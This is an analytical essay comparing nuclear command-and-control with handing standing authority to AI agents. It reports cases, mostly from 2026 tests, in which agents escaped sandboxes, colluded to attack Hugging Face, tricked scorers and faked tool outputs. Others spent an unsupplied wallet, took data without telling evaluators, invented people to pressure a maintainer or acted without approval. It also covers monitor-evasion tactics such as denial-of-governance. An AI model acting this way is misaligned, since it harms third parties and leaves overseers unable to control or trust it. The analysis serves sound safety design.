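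Better measurement makes forgery harder. The Dead Hand monitored several physical effects, so a single faulty type of instrument was less likely to mislead it. The logistics operator can likewise take one reading from the storage hardware and another from network traffic, and keep both monitors on machines that the agent and its intruder cannot reach. A determined attacker could still forge any set of readings, so the limit on what the agent may do still matters. If the agent may only isolate a few machines, a forger can disrupt operations for a few hours. If it may also counterattack, he can turn it against a victim of his choice by launching his own attack from that victim's server.

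### Loosening control in a crisis

Arceneaux argues that states which cede the ability to fire early in a crisis make unintended nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red line. He gives several reasons:

- An enemy who sees the weapons being prepared may take this as a sign of attack.
- Military officers suddenly gain influence over nuclear decisions, so what the forces do may drift from what the leaders want.
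- The handover happens just as information becomes unreliable.

Arceneaux's main example is Russia. It keeps warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime, and the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff must act together to authorize their use. If Ukraine or NATO came close to threatening something that President Putin regards as vital, Russia might move warheads from central storage to the bases and remove the locks. Officers could then fire without an order. Western governments that detected the movement might strike first, or help Ukraine do so, and Russia would be under pressure to use the weapons before losing them. Arceneaux expects much the same from North Korea, but he thinks China is safer because it would probably assemble its weapons only after extensive conventional fighting.

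Arceneaux reasons carefully about how a crisis could unfold, but he does not measure the effect of early handover. No state has used a nuclear weapon after an early handover, so there is no rate to compare. He says states choose early handover when they face a stronger enemy, and such states are in more danger of escalation whatever their command system, so the effect would be hard to measure in any case. He does establish that early handover adds ways for a crisis to go wrong.

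Some of those ways apply to the logistics agent. An intruder will not usually see that the agent has gained authority, so there is little danger of provoking a first strike. The danger of a handover amid confusion remains. Narang describes it in the Pakistani case, where units that have never had the ability to fire would suddenly receive it under extreme stress. An agent that has always worked under supervision would likewise start acting alone during its first serious attack, possibly with corrupted logs and messages.

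The operator can rehearse the handover of authority. Narang notes reports that China's missile forces routinely practise assembling and releasing weapons as if they had already suffered a nuclear attack. A logistics unit could cut the agent off from its supervisors once a month, without warning, and stage an intrusion on a copy of the network. This would test both the agent and the conditions that change its authority.

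### Taking authority back

Feaver and Geers write that leaders would struggle to resume control during a fast-moving crisis, even with communications restored. For a conditional nuclear power, the difficulty is partly military. If Pakistan sends a submarine out before Indian ships and aircraft can gather outside its ports, as Narang thinks it might, bringing the submarine home during the crisis would expose it to those forces. Returning warheads to storage would weaken the country when its leaders feel least safe.

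Software makes authority easier to withdraw in one respect, because the authority can expire without anyone sending an order. The approval service can issue a password that lasts five minutes and renew it only while the conditions still hold. The operator still has to decide how to handle some cases. The chat service may come back for thirty seconds and fail again, and the agent should not have to wait another ten minutes each time. A supervisor may return while the agent is halfway through isolating a group of machines, when stopping could leave the network in a worse state than finishing.

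An intruder can also forge the signal that ends the emergency. If the agent's authority lapses as soon as a supervisor signs in, someone with a stolen account can sign in, give no instructions, and let the encryption continue. The operator could require the supervisor to explicitly decide what to do about the fuel server before the agent's authority ends. But then a real supervisor with a poor connection may be unable to stop an agent that has misread the archive job. For act (b), that risk seems the better one to accept, since somebody can go to the server and plug it back in.

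## The objection that AI agents differ too much from nuclear commanders

The assertive, delegative and conditional positions are all based on arrangements that governments made for people. Kennedy put locks on weapons that officers guarded, and Eisenhower wrote to generals he knew. A sceptic can object that an AI agent is a different kind of subordinate doing different work, so the borrowed terms will draw an operator's attention to the wrong things. The logistics officers might make sure that nobody can wipe the fuel server without a release and conclude that they have negative control, while the agent does damage some other way.

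### Officer and weapon in one

Governments controlled nuclear weapons separately from the officers who made judgments about their use. They selected, trained and watched the officers, and they locked the weapons. With the logistics agent, the same software both reasons and acts. It concludes that the fuel server is infected, chooses a response, writes the request that the supervisor reads, and sends the command. An enabling code can block only the last of these steps.

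Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, develops this point into six failures, each tied to a capability that AI agents have and older military automation mostly lacked. For example, a drone that flies between programmed points does not interpret instructions, so it cannot misinterpret them.

Sahoo uses the term "interpretive divergence" for the failure in which an agent understands an order differently from how the person meant it. Suppose the duty officer writes "keep the fuel moving tonight", meaning that nothing should interrupt the convoys. An intruder has planted a note in the logs saying that the convoys now load from a backup system. The agent concludes that the convoys no longer need the fuel server and asks to isolate it. The officer's order is genuine, so it would pass any authentication check. The lock still requires her approval, but the agent's request describes isolating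 the server as a way to keep the fuel moving.

Under correction absorption, the agent formally accepts a correction but carries on much as before. The officer tells the agent to stop treating the northern depot's traffic as hostile. The agent confirms, lifts the block, and then slows the depot's messages to a trickle under a general rule about unusual traffic. The log shows that the agent obeyed, but the depot still cannot send its orders. Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them accept it. When the commander tells those three to disregard the target, two comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, because it has gathered more evidence that seems to confirm the target. Sahoo invented the scenario and has not calibrated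 its measurements, so it can help people recognize the failure but not estimate how often it happens.

The other four need less explanation:

- Belief resistance: after weeks of logs suggesting that a thief is using a contractor's account, the agent gives little weight to the officer's statement that the contractor is genuine.
- Commitment irreversibility: the agent changes a password, deletes some old logs and shortens the period for which the system keeps backups. It had permission for each step, but together they leave no way to restore the server.
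- State divergence: nine hours into an incident the officer says "put it back as it was", and she and the agent have different states of the network in mind.
- Cascade severance: one compromised agent behaves oddly, so the others become more guarded, which makes them look odd to each other, until none of them responds properly to its supervisor.

Correction absorption fits the nuclear terms least well. It is a failure of positive control, since an authorized action does not happen when ordered, but it isn't paralysis. The order arrived on time, so a second telephone line or a deputy on the night shift would not help. Sahoo proposes dividing the change in the agent's behavior after a correction by the change the operator intended. To pass certification, an agent would have to score at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 on moderate ones. During operations, the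 agent would also receive small test corrections that it could not tell apart from ordinary commands.

Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that permissive action links never governed what officers thought either. General LeMay could conclude whatever he liked about Soviet bombers, and a lock would only have stopped him from setting off a weapon. A lock can likewise block an agent's action whatever the agent concludes. But a warhead has one dangerous function, which one lock covers. An agent has hundreds of small powers, and if the operator locks one, it may reach the same result through others, as it did with the depot's messages. Negative control therefore still works for acts that the operator can name in advance, but naming them is much harder than it was for a bomb.

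Sahoo's remedy for the small steps is an irreversibility budget. Each command gets a score from 0, if anyone can undo it, to 1, if nobody can. The agent must stop and ask once its running total reaches a limit the commander has set. This would catch the agent that gradually destroys its own backups, if somebody scored those steps sensibly. It would miss the slowed depot, because slowing messages is easy to undo and adds almost nothing to the total.

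Richard, Frase and colleagues' review of military testing, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), gives some support to both sides. It examined 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, for instance that the system's connections to other systems stay fixed. The review argues that AI agents weaken all eight, so passing the tests can give little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. Richard, Frase and colleagues still think testers can support narrower claims, including claims about limits that software enforces while the agent runs. A claim about a lock on the wipe command is of this kind, while the claim that an agent will respect its commander's intent is much broader.

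### What the officers of B-59 brought with them

A human delegate can be afraid, has a conscience, and knows that he may have to answer for what he does. People who doubt that software can replace these restraints often cite the Soviet submarine B-59, which was carrying a nuclear torpedo when American ships cornered it during the Cuban missile crisis.

Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one such torpedo. The American navy did not know about the torpedoes. It had told Moscow that it would drop small, harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, but according to the National Security Archive (2012) the captains say they never received the message. On 27 October American destroyers surrounded B-59 and began dropping charges.

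In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept group, describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees, air so bad that men fainted, and explosions that went on for hours. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. Orlov says that Savitsky lost his temper, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

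National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the usual account, in which a launch needed the consent of three senior officers and only Arkhipov refused. It notes that the exact details are controversial, and almost every part of the account is disputed.

Accounts differ on whether Savitsky gave the order. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. The National Security Archive presented Ketov's account in 2022, along with support from two more B-59 officers. Ketov was not aboard B-59, however, and neither those officers nor Orlov saw the exchange he described.

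Ketov also places the order after B-59 had surfaced, whereas Orlov places it underwater, before the decision to surface. In Ketov's account, American aircraft were firing near the submarine and shining searchlights at the men on the conning tower. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

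Accounts also differ on what the captain was allowed to do. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stricker, 2023) quotes Ketov's recollection that a vice-admiral told the captains to use the torpedo if the Americans holed the hull, below or above the waterline, or if Moscow ordered it. The admiral then advised them to "use the nuclear weapons first" and work out the rest later. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, a 2002 book by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi reported instead that only a direct order from the defence minister could authorize a nuclear torpedo. If Ketov is right, Savitsky had been given authority in advance and came close to misjudging whether its conditions applied, whereas by the book's account the launch would have been unauthorized.

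Arkhipov gave only one public account, a 1997 talk to a conference in Moscow. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he said that whether B-59 used its weapons depended on how its captain, Savitsky, interpreted the gunfire. By his account, searchlights dazzled Savitsky so badly that he could not give orders, and by the time he could see, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov suggested that if Savitsky had not been blinded, he might have dived on instinct, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them. He did not mention his own part or the nuclear torpedo on board.

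B-59 is therefore weak evidence that a delegate's conscience prevents disaster. In Orlov's account, Savitsky was ready to die for the honour of the navy, which is as human a motive as restraint. Fear of dying does appear to have restrained the captain of B-130, another of the four submarines. In an account that Burr and Blanton take from the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen, he ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He told his subordinates that he would not fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did". An AI agent has no equivalent reason to hesitate, though it also does not faint or act out of pride.

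In the accounts by Ketov and Arkhipov, dazzled eyes or a blocked ladder delayed the captain long enough for him to learn more. In Ketov's version, a second officer was also standing where he could see what the Americans were doing. An agent that reached Savitsky's conclusion would have sent the command at once. An operator can build in both protections by making the agent wait before any act that is hard to undo and by giving the decision to someone who sees different evidence. Waiting can also do harm, which on the fuel server means files lost to encryption.

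This objection removes the reason for being relaxed about delegation, which rested on Eisenhower's confidence in his generals, but the distinction between delegative and assertive command still holds.

### Restraint that an attacker can argue away

Burak Oktenli warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that a system's own restraint "can be talked away", as it was in the 2025 intrusion. Enemies deceive officers too, and officers can be misled without an enemy's help, as Savitsky was. But an officer is harder to deceive completely, because an attacker would have to falsify what he learns from his radio, his colleagues and his own eyes. The logistics agent gets its information only from logs, messages and sensor readings, and an intruder may already be able to falsify most of them.

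The nuclear distinctions also fit theft better than persuasion. Somebody who steals a warhead has custody, and somebody who steals a code has part of the capability. An intruder who persuades the agent that headquarters wants the fuel server isolated has neither, but he can still use the agent's powers. Feaver's category of use by third parties covers this case only if it includes people who never touch the weapon.

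The intruder can also rehearse his attack, which nobody could have done with Savitsky in 1962. If the logistics agent runs on a model sold to the public, he can try a thousand forged messages on his own copy and send the agent the one that worked.

Copies cause a related problem for the defenders. The two-person rule protects a weapon because two people will seldom both be deranged, bribed or deceived on the same day. Suppose each of three reviewers approves one forged request in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three approve the same forgery one time in a thousand. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of each copy's errors come from a shared weakness that makes all three fail together. All three then approve about one forgery in twenty, fifty times as often. In either case, someone reading a log full of unanimous approvals would find it reassuring.

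Oktenli infers this from how people make the copies and gives no measurements. Copies of a model do not always answer alike, since each may have seen different messages and most systems add some randomness to a model's answers. Officers are not fully independent either, because they attend the same academies and one false radar warning can mislead a whole headquarters. The gap in independence between people and copies is probably real, but its size matters a great deal and may differ from one forged message to the next.

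The two-person rule still works for agents if the second party is of a different kind. A human, a model from another developer or a simple program that reads the disk directly would each have different weaknesses from the agent's copies. Locks still work as well, because persuasion has no effect on a server that refuses every wipe command without a password. All of this favours a stricter posture for agents than for officers.

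One advantage of having copies is that an operator can put a copy through ten thousand staged intrusions and learn something about every agent built on the same model, which no air force could do with a general. The operator can also correct all of the agents with one change. Richard and colleagues caution that an agent that keeps a memory between tasks is no longer the system the testers examined, even if nobody has altered it, so the testers' evidence goes out of date.

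### Attacks every day

The American military has prepared for nuclear war but has not fought one since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Feaver and Geers contrast this with computer networks, where the American government and private companies face some form of attack almost all the time and the public tolerates much of it. They expect the always/never dilemma to take a different form on networks for some time. Later in the chapter they go further, writing that cyber attacks do not pose the dilemma because they do not threaten the country's existence.

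The most important difference is how often the authority is used. Nobody knows how often a commander with advance authority would fire wrongly, because the occasion never arose. The logistics agent may block several hundred addresses a day, so its operators can count the mistaken blocks, track whether they are increasing, and compare them with human administrators' mistakes. They can measure positive control in the same way. Narang's complaint that nobody can fully test a nuclear command system until it has to work does not apply to an agent in daily use.

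When operators can estimate how often an agent will err and how much harm each error will do, "never" is no longer the obvious standard. Suppose that isolating a healthy fuel server loses three hours of deliveries, and isolating one under attack saves thirty. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is genuine, isolation is worthwhile on average when 30*p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in eleven. An operator who insisted that the agent never isolate a healthy server would lose far more fuel than one who accepted several false alarms for each real attack. For wiping, suppose that a mistake destroys twenty-four hours of orders, while wiping at once instead of in the morning saves only two. The same calculation then requires *p* to be above 92 per cent. Nobody can express the harm of disabling a server abroad in hours of deliveries, so "never without a release" remains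 a sensible rule there.

The sum concerns mistaken actions. Unauthorized actions deserve less tolerance even when they do no harm, but they are still worth counting, because a count of them in small matters gives early warning of unauthorized actions in large ones.

The agent's errors can be hard to count. An operator notices a depot that has lost its connection, but an intrusion that the agent ignored may stay hidden for months. Feaver and Geers call damage assessment in cyber operations notoriously difficult, and they say many organizations do not have a good map of their own networks. Such an organization cannot tell how many machines the agent has wrongly left alone. Feaver and Geers also warn that nearly all communications now travel over the same wires, so an act against one target can do unintended damage elsewhere. Their view that the dilemma does not apply depends on the harm staying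 limited, and they qualify it with "at least not yet".

An agent can still fail in the two ways that "always" and "never" describe, by not acting when it should or by acting when it shouldn't. But the absolute standard applies only to the few acts whose harm nobody can reverse or put a value on. The nuclear comparison works best for those acts. It is nearly useless for blocking an address, where the ordinary practice of tuning a spam filter would be a better guide.

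### Whether another vocabulary would do better

The nuclear terms apply to any subordinate who has the means to do serious harm and whose reliability is uncertain. That includes an AI agent that can be persuaded, cannot be punished and acts without delay. On that view, these three differences are reasons to control an agent more tightly than an officer, and only the constant, reversible nature of network attacks is a reason to control it more loosely. Despite all four differences, it still matters who has the authority to act and who has the means.

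Sahoo proposes replacing part of this vocabulary with a control quality score. Sahoo argues that the military debate treats human control as something a system either has or lacks, when people should measure it from minute to minute. The score is the lowest of six measures, one for each failure, that run from 0 to 1. Above 0.8 the agent works normally. Below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 it needs explicit authorization for each action, and below 0.2 it falls back on a fixed safe behaviour. Software outside the agent enforces these limits.

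The complaint about yes-or-no thinking does not apply to Narang, who places states along a range. Sahoo describes conditional control in reverse, with the agent losing authority as a crisis deepens, whereas Pakistani officers would probably gain it.

The scoring works poorly for the failure that Sahoo describes best. The drone that followed 40 per cent of its order scores 0.4 divided by the required 0.6, or about 0.67, which is above the level at which restrictions begin. In the scenario, restrictions start only because a different measure, of the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, has fallen to 0.58.

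A harder problem arises when the link to the supervisor fails. One of the six measures is the time since the agent and its operator last confirmed that they shared the same picture. After a long enough silence, this measure falls to zero and takes the overall score with it, and the agent is no longer allowed to act on its own initiative. This conflicts with another of Sahoo's rules, which would let an agent that misses a check-in continue with reversible actions. Under the scoring rule, an intruder could take down the chat service and wait until the agent guarding the fuel server can no longer act on its own initiative. Sahoo calls this kind of attack denial-of-governance and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random. That would make it harder to predict when the agent will lose its authority, but an intruder who can keep the link down does not need to predict it.

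## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

Under Sahoo's scoring, an agent that loses contact with its supervisor would lose authority, while the delegative position would let it keep what it has. Which is wiser depends heavily on whether the agent stays within its instructions when nobody can stop it. Eisenhower had to judge this from what he knew of his generals. For AI agents, there is a good deal of evidence from 2026, most of it from cybersecurity tests in which some agents did more than the testers had allowed.

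Some cases involved unauthorized or mistaken action by the agents, but many of the 2026 cases also involved an error by the testers, who had set a task that nobody could complete as instructed or left open an access they meant to close. An agent's action in these wrongly configured cases can still be unauthorized, just as stealing from a house is still burglary if the owner forgot to lock the door.

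### Clear instructions, broken anyway

The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model not intended for release, and a few on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the models without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that come with its products because it wanted to measure them at full strength. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some got out of the test environment, ran code on 41 of the worker programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

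OpenAI then let outside researchers read what the agents had written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. The task instructions told each agent to use only the flaw named in its task, and warned that any other route would count as failure. The agents' logged reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The attack was plainly unauthorized, and it is hard to see how clearer instructions would have helped.

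At least one agent refused. It suspected another agent of uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part, according to the paraphrase of its reasoning in *Brief independent investigation*. But refusals were rare. Of the 533 agents the investigators looked at, all of which had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Most of the 500 or so board users who stayed out cannot be counted as refusers, because they were not using the board at the height of the attack, when the 700 attackers were the vast majority of its users.

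The failure rate in this case therefore depends on which agents one counts. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but nearly all the agents that found the board and stayed on it took part. The first figure is the better guide to how often an agent will exceed its authority on an average day, and the second to what agents will do when they have an opportunity and other agents are present.

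The agents also took orders from one another. One agent, with a larger budget than most, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that came down from it. Admiral Felt had authority from the president to pass to the Seventh Fleet. No agent here had authority over any other, yet agents followed the assignments. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes the habit spread from that training. The logistics agent could face the same problem if an intruder posts instructions in the style of a fellow agent.

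The test was also wrongly configured. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. It had unintentionally given many agents tasks they had no permitted way to complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, but only 22 per cent are unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions were cheats.

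The case is still relevant despite this. Suppose the operator tells the logistics agent to keep the fuel system running, and during an attack none of its permitted acts can do that. The agent then also has a task with no permitted solution, and this will happen most often in the situations for which people want to grant standing authority.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They had some 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

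OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all coming together. Its later disclosures make that harder to accept. In October it published four more cases, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI rated two of them critical and had neither discovered nor disclosed them until months later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian account based on Fortune's, gives the details:

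- A model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not supplied and spent from it to complete its task.
- An agent that had to search for public information got into an organization's internal system, changed it, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not tell the evaluators.
- An agent kept trying after a government website blocked it, and took hospital-bed records covering 24 years.
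- An agent that knew it must not use the web found a way to use it anyway, and went on improving the method after it had finished the task.

Financiarul describes each of these as the work of a single agent, without others urging it on. In the wallet case, the model considered in its logged reasoning whether it had permission, then dismissed the question on the grounds that the details were public, the money might be stolen anyway, and the owner had perhaps abandoned it. General LeMay had similarly reasoned that having the bombers gave him the right to use them.

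### Where the boundary was unclear

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve hidden data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

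Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, in one run. The rates by model are calculated from these run counts. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for each rate, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Range for the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1–15% |
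| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

The runs were not independent, so the ranges should be wider. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and also left accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

These actions are harder to classify than those in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says in its statement on the test that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI meant the agents' authority to stop at the simulated networks, but by its own account it did not tell them to avoid using the open internet in this way or deceiving people. It had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within its scope. Agents behaved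 the same way in other runs, where the prompt was correct.

It is also unclear whether the agents knew their targets were real. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper on activity directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". If an agent took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its act was partly a mistake. AISI says the evidence on this is mixed. The same doubt complicates the monthly rehearsals that would suit the logistics agent, because an agent that often meets staged intrusions may treat a real server as part of the exercise.

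According to METR, Anthropic has also reported agents that broke out of their closed test environments to cheat on tasks (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Leaving such an environment is unauthorized even if no written rule forbids it, because the environment is meant to keep the agent in.

In October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about several disclosures by AI developers that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluation. CERT-In said that the models' actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". It did not name the developers, but *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, in The Indian Express, reports that a senior official identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI. The models got in with credentials that the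 organizations had left exposed, in one case as passwords in plain text, and none of the organizations noticed. The example of the agent on the logistics network, which finds a password in a configuration file, is evidently plausible.

### Whether newer models keep to their scope

People who favour delegation can hope that the problem shrinks as models improve. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's main model, is mixed.

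In September AISI published an evaluation that simulated opportunities for a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software other people install. Astra engaged in these simulated attacks without authorization more often than previous OpenAI models did.

OpenAI reports nearly the opposite ranking. It says in the system card released with Astra that the model is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model is significantly less likely to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic office and browsing settings.

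Both sets of results can be true. OpenAI's simulation used the kind of work its staff give the model every day, in which serious opportunities for misconduct may be rare, while AISI's centered on such an opportunity. Astra may also attack more often partly because it is the stronger hacker and sees ways to attack that Sol would miss. That is little comfort to the operator of the logistics agent, because a more capable agent does more damage when it exceeds its authority.

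Tests that give an agent an opportunity to exceed its authority measure how often it takes that opportunity. To estimate how often the agent would exceed its authority in ordinary service, an operator would also have to know how often such opportunities arise. If one task in 500 offered an opportunity and the agent took 30 per cent of them, it would exceed its authority in about 0.06 per cent of tasks. That estimate holds only if the opportunities arise by chance, and not when an intruder on the network chooses which tasks contain them.

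*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, highlights outside evaluations described in OpenAI's system card. In some of them, Astra asked for permission, received no human approval, and went ahead. An agent that does this treats silence as consent, even though its designers may think they have built a system that waits for a release. A server that requires a password before carrying out a command prevents this.

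The most encouraging result concerns the setting in which a model runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope during ExploitGym tasks. With the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's Codex product, the rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the rate in the sparser research set-up. This is a relative figure, so if the research set-up produced violations in half of all runs, the product would produce them in fewer than one run in 200. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls them preliminary. Even so, they suggest that the instructions and software an operator puts around a model affect its conduct about as much as the choice of model does.

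### Figures from ordinary work

Most of these cases come from tests with the safeguards off. There is very little evidence on how often agents exceed their authority in routine work with the safeguards on, which an operator deciding on a standing grant of authority would want to know.

Mascellino (2026), *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65 per cent is a share of firms and reveals almost nothing about how often an agent misbehaves. If every firm had run 100 agent tasks and each task carried the same independent risk, a 1 per cent risk per task would leave about 65 per cent of firms with at least one incident. At 10,000 tasks per firm, a risk of one in 10,000 would give about the same result. The survey also relies on firms noticing incidents and on their own idea of what was in scope, so some of the incidents may have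 been mistakes or the result of permissions set too wide.

OpenAI's 54,000 simulated tasks come closest to showing how often agents exceed their authority in routine use. However, the result is that one model drew half as many flags as another, Sol, which doesn't give a rate unless Sol's is known. The flags are also only an automatic reviewer's suspicions. OpenAI warns that its alignment results have limits because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

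Counts of public incidents have no denominator, so they cannot show how often such incidents happen. By the end of October, Manifold Security, which sells AI security, had listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, so readers usually cannot tell whether an incident involved the agent they run. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and asked companies to log them systematically.

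Banks may eventually produce better figures. In late November, Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) described several large and mid-sized American banks restricting their own agents' credentials, running time and access, although no bank had suffered such a bypass. One of Reuters' sources said banks also need to record which systems an agent reached, what it did there and whether a person approved. A year of such records would show how many acts agents took, how many were outside their authority, and how many of those no person had approved, but nobody has published figures like these.

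### How many clean runs

Without such figures, an operator has to test its own agent. If the agent exceeds its authority in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a *p* of 1 per cent, that chance drops below 5 per cent at 299 runs. An operator therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure to say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

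| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These tests cover only unauthorized action. Mistakenly isolating a healthy server does not count against the agent's record, and the operator should weigh that error separately against the damage from acting too late.

The operator has to choose the number of runs in advance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If it is allowed up to twenty attempts at the test, it has about a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. Repeating the test is fair only if somebody has changed the agent since the last attempt.

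A rate just below 1 per cent may also be too high. At that rate, an agent that handled 300 incidents a year would act outside its authority about three times. This may be tolerable if the agent's credential lets it do nothing worse than isolate a few machines, but it would be unacceptable if the agent could wipe servers.

The calculation breaks down when the runs are not independent. At Hugging Face 700 agents joined an attack that a handful had started, which is much closer to one failure than to 700. The same dependence can make a clean record look better than it is, because copies of one model share weaknesses, and thirty copies that face the same staged intrusion will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group of similar ones and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly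 results within a group agree. If 300 runs repeat ten scenarios thirty times each and *r* is one half, they count as about 19 independent runs, and the lowest failure rate that a clean record can rule out rises from 1 per cent to about 14. Running 300 different scenarios would give far more evidence than thousands of repeats of the same ten. The operator has to assume a value for *r*, because a clean record contains no failures from which to estimate it.

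It also breaks down when the agent changes. A vendor may replace the model, as OpenAI replaced Sol with Astra, and AISI's evaluation suggests that the rate can rise when that happens. Smaller changes matter too. If OpenAI's preliminary result is right, the standing instructions and software around a model can lower the rate a hundredfold, so an operator who rewrites them or connects a new tool could raise it without realizing. The count should start again at zero after any such change. Rebuilding it is laborious, but the operator can run copies of the agent against staged intrusions overnight.

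An agent's behaviour on routine tasks does not show how it will behave in unusual conditions. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in 10,000 routine tasks, but one time in five when it cannot complete a task by permitted means. The probability that it stays within its authority throughout 300 routine tasks is 97 per cent. That record would be accurate, but the operator could not use it to predict what the agent would do on the night of the attack on the fuel server.

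A run also counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a violation. OpenAI found three of the four June cases in August or September. In the hospital case, another AI model checked the agent's answers but did not consistently flag what the agent had done to get them. If reviewers catch half of all violations, 300 runs without a known violation support a claim that the violation rate is below 2 per cent, and a claim of below 1 per cent takes about 600. Reviewers should therefore examine the agent's actions on the network as well as its results, and keep the logs where the agent cannot reach them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained tool outputs that the agents had faked, although the fakes they found were small and obvious.

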